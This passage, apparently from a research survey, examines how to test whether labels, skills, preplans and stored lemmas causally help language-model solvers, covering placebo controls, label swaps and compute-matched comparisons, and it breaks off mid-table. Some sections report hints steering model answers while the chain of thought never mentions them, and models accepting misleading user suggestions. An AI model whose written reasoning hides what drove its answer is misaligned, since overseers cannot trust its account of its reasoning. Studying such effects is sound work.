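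The end of a chain of thought often contains the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked GSM8K solutions and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. So the model was mostly copying the answer. The effect weakened in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-32B gave that wrong answer in only about 1 percent of cases. Bao and colleagues treated the answer sentence as separate from the reasoning, but the last step of a solution can already contain the result, which may account for some of their large effects.

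Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the work to reasoning models, which produce long exploratory thinking before the steps they present. These models had the causal chain in 19 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 30 for ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication fell from 99.0 to 65.2 percent when the researchers randomised the presented steps, but only to 98.8 percent when they randomised the thinking. The higher rate of causal chains seems to come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained only to imitate another model's reasoning had the causal chain in half their cases, no more often than a comparable ordinary model.

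The 2024 table is therefore a poor guide to newer models. Even GPT-4's results did not fully hold, since its structure on GSM8K changed from causal chain to isolation. This may be because Fu and colleagues used only randomised reasoning, while the earlier study also used correct reasoning.

### Mediation through the reasoning text

A significance test shows whether one variable affects another, while mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passes along each route. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) crossed questions with reasoning, as the seating example crosses questions with labels. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaced Vulcan with Neptune, who is a sea god like Poseidon. They gave models one version of the question with the reasoning written for the other.

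On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the effect on GPT-4's answers was 40.0 points through the reasoning and 22.2 points directly from the question. On GSM8K the direct effect was larger, at 30.0 points compared with 21.0 through the reasoning. ChatGPT's GSM8K answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning, with 56.3 points through it and 1.0 directly. GPT-4, the stronger model, made more direct use of the question, which would also make it harder to mislead with a wrong label, although Paul and colleagues did not test labels.

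Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, come closer to the case of a label, because they added a short piece of text to the prompt and followed its effect. The text was a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They measured the probability p of the hinted option with these two formulas:

direct effect = E[p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)]

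indirect effect = E[p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)]

In three small models, reasoning written under the professor hint made the hinted option more likely, even when the hint had been removed from the prompt and the reasoning had never mentioned it. Whether this indirect effect was larger than the hint's direct effect on the answer varied by model and type of hint. The direct effect was larger on two of the three datasets for Gemma 3 4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama 3 8B. The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag in the prompt gave the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. Results were also mixed for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, and the reasoning Qwen wrote under the metadata hint made the hinted option less likely.

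Zaman and Srivastava used another model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, but it found only 31 percent of the mentions that people found, so some of the reasoning they counted as not mentioning the hint may have done so. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting by hand 40 chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

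If labels work like hints, a label could influence many small choices in a solution, such as which fact to recall or whether to return to an earlier step, even if the label never appears in the solution. Searching the reasoning for the label's name would miss that influence.

The written reasoning is also only part of what happens between the question and the answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) replaced models' internal activations at the positions of the reasoning text and compared the damage with the damage from matched replacements elsewhere. In some cases the reasoning text read plausibly but had almost no influence of its own. Models trained for reasoning tended to depend on it more. An effect that bypasses the written reasoning may therefore still involve several unwritten steps of computation.

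Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that most experiments change the visible text, the model's internal states, and the amount of computation together. The same is true of labels, on a small scale. A solver that writes `circular_arrangements` before it starts gains both a relevant phrase to read and a few more tokens in which to process the question. If removing the label lowers its accuracy, the loss of either could be the reason.

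## Removing the label

Removing a label can take away its words, the computation that went with them, or both, depending on how the experimenter does it.

Suppose the solver begins the round-table question with this: "Only the five people's positions relative to one another count. Problem type: `circular_arrangements`." If the experimenter never asks for a label, the solver may not write the first sentence either. Accuracy could then fall even if the label itself was useless, because the solver loses a short analysis containing the key to the problem, along with the tokens and computing time spent on it. The experimenter could instead let the solver write both sentences, delete the second, and have the solver continue from the edited text, which keeps the analysis and removes only the label's few tokens.

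When a separate model writes the label, the solver receives the same prompt under both methods, so they differ only in the compute used for the labelling call.

The experimenter can also keep the label line and fill it with "unspecified". This preserves the format, which matters most for a solver trained with that line filled in. The loss of accuracy can be small. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave a model a content-free placeholder instead of its own analysis of the problem, and its accuracy fell only from 97.2 to 94.2 percent.

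Placebo text has the same length and form as the label but no relevant content. It replaces the missing tokens but not the analysis involved in generating a label, because the solver only reads it. For a two-word label, the closest placebo is a neutral name such as `group_17`. An unrelated name, such as `office_supplies` above a seating problem, would be a wrong label.

Another option for larger skills is to leave the skill in place and forbid its use. The control prompt in *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) tells the agent to solve the task without opening or relying on any installed skill. An agent that opens one fails the condition even if it completes the task. This rule is harder to enforce for a bare label, because silently classifying a problem leaves no trace, unlike opening a file.

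| Version of "no label" | What changes besides the label |
|---|---|
| Never ask for one | In a single run, the solver may also skip the analysis before the label. With a separate labeller, only the cost changes. |
| Ask, then delete it | The text becomes shorter by the length of the label. |
| Empty placeholder | The format stays, but the solver may react to the blank. |
| Placebo text | Length and form stay, but the solver reads new content. |
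| Forbid its use | The prompt gains a prohibition, and the material stays within reach. |

The right way to remove the label depends on the claim being tested. A developer deciding whether to switch on a labelling step should compare it with never asking for a label, since Zhang treats a module's extra computation as part of what the comparison measures. Testing whether the label's meaning helps the solver requires a placebo. To test whether labelling is a good use of computing time, both systems must use the same amount.

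### When the placebo has an effect

Irrelevant text can change a solver's answers. In *SkillCenter*, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,979 programming and data tasks with no skills, with skills found by keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length. It solved 77 fewer tasks with the retrieved skills than with none, and 57 fewer with the irrelevant skills. Most of the harm apparently came from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its topic.

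A placebo closer to the subject can itself change the behavior being tested. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested published writing skills against placebos that gave general advice on the same activity but left out the rules the test graded. The placebo for news writing still changed how often a Nemotron model used forms covered by those rules. One form, involving the word "over", appeared in 15 of 43 news briefs with the placebo and in 1 without it. Another, involving sums of money, appeared in 11 of 42 with the placebo and in 1 without it. General advice about newsroom craft may have been enough to prompt a newspaper style. The placebo also had a different name from the real skill, so the name could have contributed.

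If a real skill and such a placebo produce the same result, the skill's specific rules may add nothing, but its general subject may still matter. An experiment therefore needs a condition with no added text as well as one with a placebo, to measure the placebo's own effect.

### A skill taken apart section by section

Wei-Jung Huang ran both controls in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* and also removed parts of the skills to see whether any part was useful.

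Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, for cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing structured reports. It wrote each in a single session, and nobody edited them. Each skill had a routing section of about 50 tokens on when to use it, a core procedure of about 190 tokens, and sections of worked examples and reference notes of about 225 tokens each. Huang made the shorter versions by deleting whole sections from the finished skill. Asking Gemini for a shorter skill would have also changed the wording of the remaining sections.

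Nine model configurations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted 56 tasks, 14 of each type, under five conditions. Each configuration attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 7,560 runs. Programs checked the answers, and a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least two of the three runs.

The pass rates were within 1.2 points of one another. Models passed 68.3 percent of tasks with no skill, and 67.5 percent with either the full skill or only the routing section and procedure. Adding the examples to these two sections gave 68.5 percent, and adding the notes instead gave 67.3 percent.

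Another 1,512 runs used a placebo in the same format as the skill and within 1 percent of its length. The placebo was guidance on arranging a shared office-supply station. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Tasks | No skill | Full skill | Office-supply placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 88.9 | 91.3 | 89.7 |
| Structured reports | 97.6 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Data cleaning | 57.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
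| Statistical tests | 29.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| All | 68.3 | 67.5 | 66.9 |

The full skill did 0.6 points better than the placebo (95 percent confidence interval −2.2 to 3.4) and 0.8 points worse than no skill (−3.8 to 2.0). So these skills had no large average benefit on these tasks, but the data are consistent with a benefit of a point or two.

The models sometimes followed the skills, even though the average didn't change. Across the 504 pairings of a model with a task, 19 failures became passes and 23 passes became failures with the full skill. Some of these changes must be ordinary variation between runs, but in at least one case the skill clearly influenced the output. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The reference notes recommended copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. With the notes in the prompt,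 the output followed them and failed.

Conflicts like this may explain less of the drop in data cleaning than Huang suggests. Out of 126 pairings, models passed 72 with no skill, 64 with the full skill and 66 with the office-supply text, which had no advice about missing values.

The routing section is the part of a skill most relevant to task labels, because it describes the kind of task the skill is for. But Huang kept it in every version of the skill, so no comparison isolates its effect. Each skill also appeared only with tasks of the matching type, so the routing section had little to add.

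The study has other limits. Models answered a single prompt and couldn't run code, use tools or revise their work. Each type of task had only one skill, so the result depends on the quality of four documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also drafted half of the tasks. Most importantly, the study had no expert-written skill to show that good advice could have raised the scores. Huang cites another benchmark, SkillsBench, on which human-written skills raised performance by 16.2 points and model-written ones made no difference on average. But SkillsBench used different tasks, so its results can't show that Huang's tasks would have revealed a benefit.

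### Removing the sharing and keeping the computation

Research on "library learning" shows how to remove one ingredient from a system while keeping most of its computation. Library-learning systems store lemmas or pieces of code from earlier problems to use on later ones. A stored lemma contains far more than a label, but testing its effect poses the same difficulty, because the system does a lot of extra work to produce the lemma, and that work may be what helps.

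LEGO-Prover translates written mathematical proofs into a form that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, can verify. One part of the system attempts proofs while another proves and refines lemmas and adds them to a shared library. Its developers reported that it solved 50 percent of miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 39.3 percent for a simpler method. They attributed the improvement to reusable lemmas.

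Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked LEGO-Prover's published logs. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in more than one successful proof. A lemma might still have helped as a model for a similar one, so the researchers gave every problem its own private library. The system could still propose and use lemmas within a problem, and retry the ones that failed. Over two trials on 12 problems, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test was too small to exclude a modest benefit from sharing lemmas between problems.

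They did something similar with TroVE, which stores Python functions in a library. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each problem, five of which use the library, and takes the most common answer. The researchers replaced these five with attempts that couldn't use the library. Dropping them instead might have lowered accuracy just because the vote would have had fewer answers. Accuracy went up on three of the four MATH topics they tested, and the increase was significant on two.

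If the libraries weren't helping, the reported gains needed another explanation. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found that the original comparison gave LEGO-Prover and the baseline the same number of attempts, although a LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 to 14 times as much compute. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more models. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems solved.

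| Model | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, roughly equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.8 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 29.0 | 15.7 |

LEGO-Prover did better than the baseline with four of the five models when both had the same number of attempts, but it kept a clear lead only with Llama 3.1 when both had the same cost. The results aren't comparable across models, because the researchers ran the more expensive ones on only a tenth or a fifth of the problems.

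Cutting LEGO-Prover's attempts could be unfair if a library needs time to grow. The researchers therefore also gave the baseline more attempts, although they couldn't afford enough of them with o3-mini. The baseline generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover, except again with Llama 3.1, where the extra attempts closed more than half of the gap.

On the full test set, LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 solved 30.9 percent of problems when each problem had a private lemma library and 29.0 percent when problems shared lemmas. Its advantage over the baseline therefore didn't come from reusing lemmas from other problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues speculate that Llama 3.1 may be better at improving code than at writing it in one go.

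The 2026 study also covered two other systems, TroVE and AgentOptimizer. With the same 15 attempts per problem, plain prompting scored higher than TroVE on nine of ten problem sets with Llama 3.1 and on six of ten with the older CodeLlama. AgentOptimizer, which builds a library of Python functions from training problems, reused its stored functions, but this didn't improve its accuracy. On a sample of MATH geometry problems, GPT-4o scored 64.2 percent with the library and 66.3 percent without it, and running without it cost about a ninth as much. A solver can evidently use stored material in correct solutions without solving more problems.

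### Equal budgets for newer agents

The same problem affects agents that browse the web. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested three add-on modules that record routines, code or lessons from earlier tasks. Agents with a module could take 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take 15 to make up for the tokens the modules used. A simple program also trimmed repeated text from the pages the plain agent read.

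On four websites in the WebArena benchmark, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 44.8 percent of tasks, compared with 41.0 percent for the best module, and used about 30 percent fewer tokens. On one of the sites, a copy of Reddit, the agent completed 47.5 percent of tasks with a module that stores written workflows and 45.3 percent without it when both had 10 steps. With 15 steps, the plain agent also reached 47.5 percent and still used fewer tokens.

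The budgets matched only approximately because the number of tokens an agent uses depends on what it does. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used more tokens on average than two of the three modules. The tasks were also mostly self-contained, which gives memory little chance to help.

For task labels, an equal-budget test would let the unlabelled solver use the labelling call's tokens for something else, such as longer reasoning or another answer to vote on. This comparison can be demanding, since voting over five answers worked almost as well as AdaptMI+ for the small Qwen model. Even if the labelled solver does worse, the label may still have an effect, because it could improve the reasoning a little but less than a second attempt would.

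### Whether the test could have found a benefit

If removing a label makes no difference, the label may be useless, or the tasks may be ones where no label could have helped. In Huang's study, models with no skill passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80 percent of the time and 11 less than 30 percent of the time. On the 17 tasks in between, where a benefit would be easiest to see, the full skill's effect was −2.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to 5.2, which is too wide to show whether the skill helped or hurt. Eight of the twelve models that Hu and colleagues tested had no room to improve, because they solved every problem without the skill, and deleting it changed none of their answers.

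A positive control addresses this by adding a condition that should help. *SkillCenter*, for example, tested models on conventions documented only in the skill text. On its 260 small tasks, all four models scored zero with no skill, with the placebo, and with skills found by keyword search. With the right skill, they scored between 72 and 100 percent. On 18 further tasks, which asked for details recorded in real skills from the library, scores rose from zero to between 61 and 78 percent.

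These results show that the models could read a skill and apply it, but not that the general programming tasks could have revealed a benefit, because the right skills were tried only on the separate tasks. The models already passed 87 to 96 percent of the general tasks with no skill. Almost any experiment would also detect a jump from zero to nearly 100 percent, so detecting one is weak evidence that the experiment could detect a gain of two points.

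A better control uses the same tasks as the main comparison. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task with no skill, with skills a person selected for it, and with a library of skills that the agent's software chooses from. The prompt is identical each time and never mentions a skill. The difference between the first two conditions gives a rough limit on how much the skills could help, and the difference between the last two shows how much of that help is lost when the software chooses the skills.

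A similar experiment on labels could compare no label, the model's label, and a short hint from an expert. For the seating problem, the hint might be that turning the whole table doesn't create a new arrangement. If even the hint doesn't raise accuracy, we can't learn much about the label from the experiment. If the hint helps and the label doesn't, that is good evidence that the label adds little for that solver on those problems. A label written by the expert would also be worth testing, since a gain from it would suggest that the labeller had been choosing poor categories.

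Even a convincing null result applies only to the written label. The solver may infer the category from the question, so the category could matter a great deal to its reasoning even if the label adds nothing. A wrong label could also still do harm.

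## Swapping the label for a wrong one

Removing a label shortens the prompt and changes its format. Swapping the label for a wrong one, such as replacing `circular_arrangements` with `linear_arrangements`, changes how the problem is described but keeps the prompt's length and format almost the same.

Swapping the label also allows a more specific prediction than removing it. If a solver depends on its label, removing the label should lower accuracy, but so would many other disturbances. A wrong label should push the solver towards the particular wrong answer that matches it, which the experimenter can work out beforehand.

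For example, a customer at an ice cream shop chooses three scoops from five flavours. Flavours can be repeated, and the order doesn't matter. The table shows the number of possible selections calculated under each of three labels, only the first of which is right.

| Label | Method it suggests | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `combinations_with_repetition` | Choose three of five, repeats allowed, order ignored | 35 |
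| `combinations` | Choose three different flavours, order ignored | 10 |
| `ordered_sequences` | Five choices for each scoop in turn | 125 |

Suppose the solver often answers 10 under `combinations` and 125 under `ordered_sequences`. That pattern is hard to explain except by the meanings of the labels. If the solver instead makes more mistakes under both labels but answers 10 equally often under each, the labels have made it less accurate without affecting how often it makes that particular mistake. The most informative comparison is therefore between the two wrong labels. This comparison also allows for the solver sometimes answering 10 whatever the label, which may happen because forgetting about repeated flavours is a natural mistake.

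Wang and Zhang give a problem where the choice of method determines the answer. The task is to count the integer points, within certain limits, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. One solver treated the equation as an ordinary quadratic, examined its discriminant, and counted 84 points. Another first noted that every term has degree two, which suggests factoring, then counted the points on two straight lines and got the correct answer, 117. The example shows how an early classification could lead to a particular mistake, but it isn't a label swap, because the two solvers used different reasoning formats.

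### Near and distant wrong labels

For the ice cream problem, `combinations` is a near wrong label because it belongs to the same family as the right label and suggests a method the solver can carry out. `triangle_geometry` is a distant wrong label. Geometry doesn't apply to the problem, so a solver will probably ignore the label, and if the label does cause mistakes, we can't predict which ones.

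A near label is the better test of steering, but it can be partly right. `combinations`, for example, correctly implies that order doesn't matter. If accuracy stays the same after a near swap, the solver may be ignoring labels, or it may be using what the two labels have in common.

Research on full skills gives some idea of how much distance matters. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents libraries of 5 to 100 skills, which contained the right skill for the task and wrong ones. When agents only had to pick the useful skills from a library of five, 53 percent of their picks were right if the wrong skills were similar to the right one, and 79 percent if they were dissimilar. However, the similar skills did no visible damage when agents carried out the tasks. Agents succeeded 42 percent of the time with similar skills and 36 percent with dissimilar ones.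 This is only indirect evidence about swaps, because the right skill was always in the library and an agent could open several skills.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) removed the right skills, leaving agents with general-purpose skills not written for the tasks. Claude scored 38.4 percent, still 3.0 points above its score without skills, and used a skill in only 16 percent of its runs. Kimi fell from 21.8 to 19.8 percent and Qwen from 20.5 to 19.7. The study concludes that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. That seems plausible, but the two drops are small. An agent can also leave a skill unopened, which is easier than ignoring a wrong label already in the prompt.

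Near skills can cause problems because they are on topic. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) describes skills that fit a task's subject but are wrong for the task itself, for instance because they imply an incompatible approach or bring in incompatible software. Tank and Nama found regressions in which a skill's procedure overrode the agent's interpretation of its inputs. In both cases, the problems came from the skill's content rather than its name.

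### The right procedure under the wrong name

Hu and colleagues separated names from content by changing one and keeping the other. Their main test used 300 logic problems about invented categories. In a typical problem, Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, and so on through a chain of 2 to 10 steps, and the model must judge whether Alex is loud. The made-up words prevent a model from answering from memory. Each problem also contains three false trails that lead to the opposite answer. A solver follows one by reading a certain rule backwards, as if "every A is a B" also meant that every B is an A.

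The correct skill, Forward Chaining, is an instruction to apply rules in one direction only. A second skill, Contradiction Checking, is an instruction to try to derive the opposite of a candidate answer from the same facts and rules, and to revise the answer if that succeeds. In the name swap, the solver received the Forward Chaining procedure under the heading "Contradiction Checking". In the content swap, it received the Contradiction Checking procedure under the heading "Forward Chaining".

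Three of the twelve models gained a lot from the correct skill. The table shows their accuracy without a skill (in percent) and the change in each condition (in percentage points).

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 29 | 39 | 57 |
| Correct skill | +52 | +49 | +17 |
| Correct skill, reworded | +56 | +47 | +14 |
| Name swap | +50 | +43 | +16 |
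| Content swap | −1 | +7 | +1 |
| Irrelevant skill | 0 | +2 | +1 |

In all three models, most of the gain remained with the wrong name but disappeared with the other procedure. GPT-5.4-nano lost 6 points, or about 18 problems, when only the name changed. But rewording the procedure without changing its meaning also moved scores by as much as 4 points, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 7 points higher with the wrong name than with the right one. In the other ten models, scores with the right and wrong names were within 3 points of each other. Hu and colleagues mostly used settings that make a model's output repeatable and ran each condition once, so they could have missed small effects of the name.

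No condition gave the solver the Contradiction Checking procedure under its own name. Without that condition, a low score in the content swap could mean either that the procedure doesn't help or that the mismatched heading made it less effective. The first explanation is much more likely, because a mismatched heading did so little harm to Forward Chaining.

The content swap is also a mild, near swap. Contradiction Checking is a valid way to work on these problems, so the solver lost good advice but wasn't misled. Accordingly, no model fell more than 4 points below its score with no skill provided. The experiment is closer to replacing the advice with a well-matched placebo than to telling a solver to use the wrong method.

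The two GPT-5.4 models had so much to gain because they scored well below chance without a skill. Half of the statements were true and half false, so guessing would give about 50 percent. GPT-5.4-nano answered "False" on 258 of the 300 problems. Hu and colleagues note that such errors are consistent with following the false trails, although one can't tell from the answers alone which trail a model followed. Forward Chaining includes a warning against exactly the mistake that leads onto those trails. A procedure that corrects a systematic error can produce a very large gain, and its name was unlikely to have as large an effect.

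For the other nine models, the correct skill changed accuracy by 5 points or less, so a swap had no gain to take away. The same was true in the second test, where six of the models attempted 283 competition problems from MATH. They scored between 77 and 87 percent with no skill, and no condition changed any model's accuracy by more than 5 points. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model even gained more from a deliberately corrupted version of the skill (5 points) than from the correct version (3 points). Small average changes can hide individual answers that changed in both directions and cancelled out, but they give no reason to prefer the right name or the right content.

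Hu and colleagues also tested wrong advice. They took the Forward Chaining skill and added a rule that lets the solver read rules backwards, which leads it astray. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 100 to 81 percent. No other condition lowered it by more than 1 point, so the added rule very probably caused the drop. Most models did about as well as with the correct skill, which suggests that they ignored the bad rule or didn't need to apply it. But a true-or-false question has only one possible wrong answer, so we can't tell from that answer whether the solver followed the bad advice or was merely confused by it. We could tell with the ice cream problem, because each wrong label has its own wrong answer.

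The irrelevant skill replaced both the name and the content with distant ones, and in a few models it did more harm than the content swap. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 10 points with the irrelevant skill and 4 with the content swap, and GPT-4.1-nano lost 7 and 3, respectively. Some of the DeepSeek model's losses may be answers that the scoring program couldn't read and counted as wrong.

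These results concern a name above a full procedure, not a name alone. In *RLAD* (2025), one model wrote short "abstractions", or useful ideas about a mathematics problem, and another model read them before solving it. The abstractions improved accuracy only if they were more than a few uninformative words and the solver could interpret and use them. This fits the finding that most of the effect comes from the content. However, *RLAD* tests whether a short text can help, and a text too short to help may still mislead.

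### A preplan from another problem

Wang and Zhang studied "preplans", which are closer to task labels because the model writes them about the specific problem before starting to solve it. A preplan is a paragraph that names the type of problem, the concepts likely to be useful, the conditions to watch and the likely pitfalls. The model then writes a numbered plan and carries it out. A preplan is much longer than a label, but it often opens with one, such as "This is a modular arithmetic problem".

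To teach this format, they had a large Qwen model write preplans and plans for training problems, and had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions that followed the plans. A filter discarded preplans that had already begun the calculation. They trained four smaller models to imitate the remaining examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers but also rewarded plans that followed their preplans.

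At test time, the researchers replaced a model's own preplan with a preplan from a different problem, a generic text with no content, or the same preplan with its sentences reordered. The model then wrote the plan and solution from there. Wang and Zhang call the reordered condition "shuffled", but it doesn't swap labels between problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the most common of 16 answers as the model's answer to each problem. The bottom two rows are for the same models before training.

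| Condition | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own preplan | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
| Own preplan, sentences reordered | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Generic preplan | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| Preplan from another problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 96.0 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| Untrained, asked to analyse first | 96.4 | 80.4 | 87.6 | 58.0 |

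Performance collapsed when the models were given a preplan from another problem. Wang and Zhang argue that an unrelated preplan would have been harmless if the models ignored their preplans, so the models must use them. They are right that the models read the preplan and act on it. Replacing the preplan with generic text did little damage, so replacement alone can't explain the collapse.

Qwen3 4B lost 50.4 points with another problem's preplan but only 3.0 with a generic one. Qwen2.5 7B lost 57.0 and 4.6 points, respectively. The loss with a generic preplan is the better guide to how much a model's own preplan had been adding, so the large losses with another problem's preplan don't show that a model's own preplan contributes very much.

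Wang and Zhang also conclude that the models rely on the information in the preplan and not on the order of its sentences. This holds for Qwen3 4B, where reordering lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Reordering lowered Llama's score by 8.0 points, to slightly below its score with the generic text. Either Llama relied heavily on the order, or the disordered text itself made its performance worse. Even in the three Qwen models, the reordered preplan beat the generic one by just 0.8 to 2.4 points. The evidence that relevant content helps is therefore much weaker than the evidence that foreign content hurts.

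One reason the collapse was so large is that training rewarded plans for following their preplans. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored how closely each plan followed its preplan, and its instructions included the line "A correct plan that ignores the preplan should still score LOW". A plan could earn the top score only if it would have been different under a different preplan. This bonus was at most a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. But the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem, and when all eight are correct, following the preplan is one of the few things that can make their scores differ. The imitation stage also encouraged plans to follow their preplans, since the model that wrote the example plans was told to follow the preplan's strategy faithfully.

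The researchers trained the models to follow preplans, and the models followed them. Wang and Zhang would probably accept this description, since they attribute the reliance to the adherence reward. The result therefore can't show how strongly an ordinary model depends on its own classification of a problem. They also trained versions without the adherence reward, which scored 0.4 to 1.0 points lower on MATH-500 than versions with it. Giving those versions another problem's preplan would have shown how much of the collapse came from the reward.

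The effect may be weak in untrained models. In the bottom rows of the table, asking these models to analyse the problem type, concepts and pitfalls before planning changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and 2.8 points. But no untrained model received another problem's preplan, so we don't know whether these models would have followed one.

A preplan from another problem also introduces details of that problem along with the wrong category. One preplan that passed the filter includes the factorization of 1001 into 7, 11 and 13 and a suggestion to combine "the given congruences", which are statements about remainders. Above the ice cream problem, it would describe numbers and conditions that the problem doesn't contain. Accuracy would fall whether the model used the wrong method because of the words "modular arithmetic" or started solving the problem that the preplan seems to be about.

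Two further swaps could separate these explanations. One would use a preplan from another problem of the same type, so the category is right but the details are wrong. If this does nearly as much harm as the original swap, the foreign details are the main cause. The other would use a preplan that names the wrong category but includes no numbers or conditions. If this does nearly as much harm as the original, the wrong category is the main cause. It would also help to check whether the wrong answers match the answer to the problem the preplan came from.

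The models could still solve many of the problems. When given another problem's preplan, Qwen3 4B found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 79.2 percent of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 46.8 percent. So on nearly a third of the problems, at least one attempt reached the right answer despite the misleading preplan, but the most common answer was wrong.

### Influence or obedience

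A solver may use a wrong label because labels normally organise its reasoning, or because it follows claims in its prompt. Either would produce answers of 10 and 125 on the ice cream problem. Both are real causal effects, but only the first would help us much in understanding the role of labels the solver writes itself.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily recent models follow bad suggestions by adding a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, the suggestion was one sentence proposing a wrong concept or line of thought, without stating a wrong answer. This is very similar to a wrong task label. Accuracy fell in all five models, most in GPT-5.5 (from 45.4 to 38.2 percent) and least in Gemini 3.7 Flash (from 51.8 to 48.5 percent).

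The harm from a misleading suggestion depended on the rest of the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 77.2 percent with no suggestion and 68.8 percent with a misleading one. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the user's suggestions, which were still misleading, the model fixed 50.2 percent of the same bugs. The instruction thus increased the loss from about 8 percentage points to 27. An experimenter who introduces a label with "Use this label to solve the problem" may therefore measure a much larger effect than one who includes the label without an instruction.

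On Humanity's Last Exam, a general warning that users may suggest the wrong approach raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 41.5 to 48.8 percent, above the 46.8 percent it scored with no suggestion. No condition included the warning without the suggestion, so some of this gain may come from the warning making the model more careful in general. On SWE-bench Verified, the same kind of warning left Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.6 percent and helped two other Gemini models by 1 or 2 points. Evidently, a model cannot always ignore a wrong suggestion when asked to.

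"Obedience" may also be too strong a word for much of this. Wu and colleagues had another model classify the cases in which agents followed a bad suggestion. In 54 to 89 percent of these cases, depending on the agent, it accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. Explicit appeals to the user's authority made up 10 percent or less. A solver might accept a wrong label in the same way, because the label looks like information about the problem and the solver has no particular reason to doubt it.

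A solver can also resist or fail to use text that would have helped it. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that software agents given no plan still showed traces of the standard sequence of steps. When the step of reproducing the bug was deleted from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed the plan less closely, which the study attributes to that step being part of how the models already work. Agents also did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. The effect of altered text thus depends on how it interacts with the model's habits. If a solver keeps counting scoops correctly under the label `combinations`, it may not need categories, or its own classification may override the printed one.

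An experimenter can vary the pressure to comply while keeping the label the same. One prompt could present `combinations` as the user's instruction, another could present it as an unreliable program's guess, and a third could tell the solver to check the label before using it. If the 10s disappear once the label looks unreliable, the first prompt mostly measured trust in the label's source. The experimenter could also let the solver write its own label, then replace that label inside the chain of thought, where no user appears to be making a request. This is closer to ordinary use, although the solver might still notice that the label doesn't fit the surrounding text.

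## Random and shuffled labels as controls

In a label swap, an experimenter has to choose a wrong label for each problem, and may choose especially misleading ones if they expect labels to matter. Random and shuffled labels leave that choice to chance, and a program can apply them to thousands of problems. These labels test whether a label has to fit its problem to help. Wang and Zhang ran a control of this kind when they used preplans from other problems.

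### What each control keeps the same

A program shuffles the labeller's labels among the same problems. Each label keeps its wording and frequency but usually appears above the wrong problem. The table compares this control with four others. The last column gives the rival explanation that can be ruled out if the solver does better with the original labels than with the control.

| Control | What it keeps | Rival explanation it rules out |
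|---|---|---|
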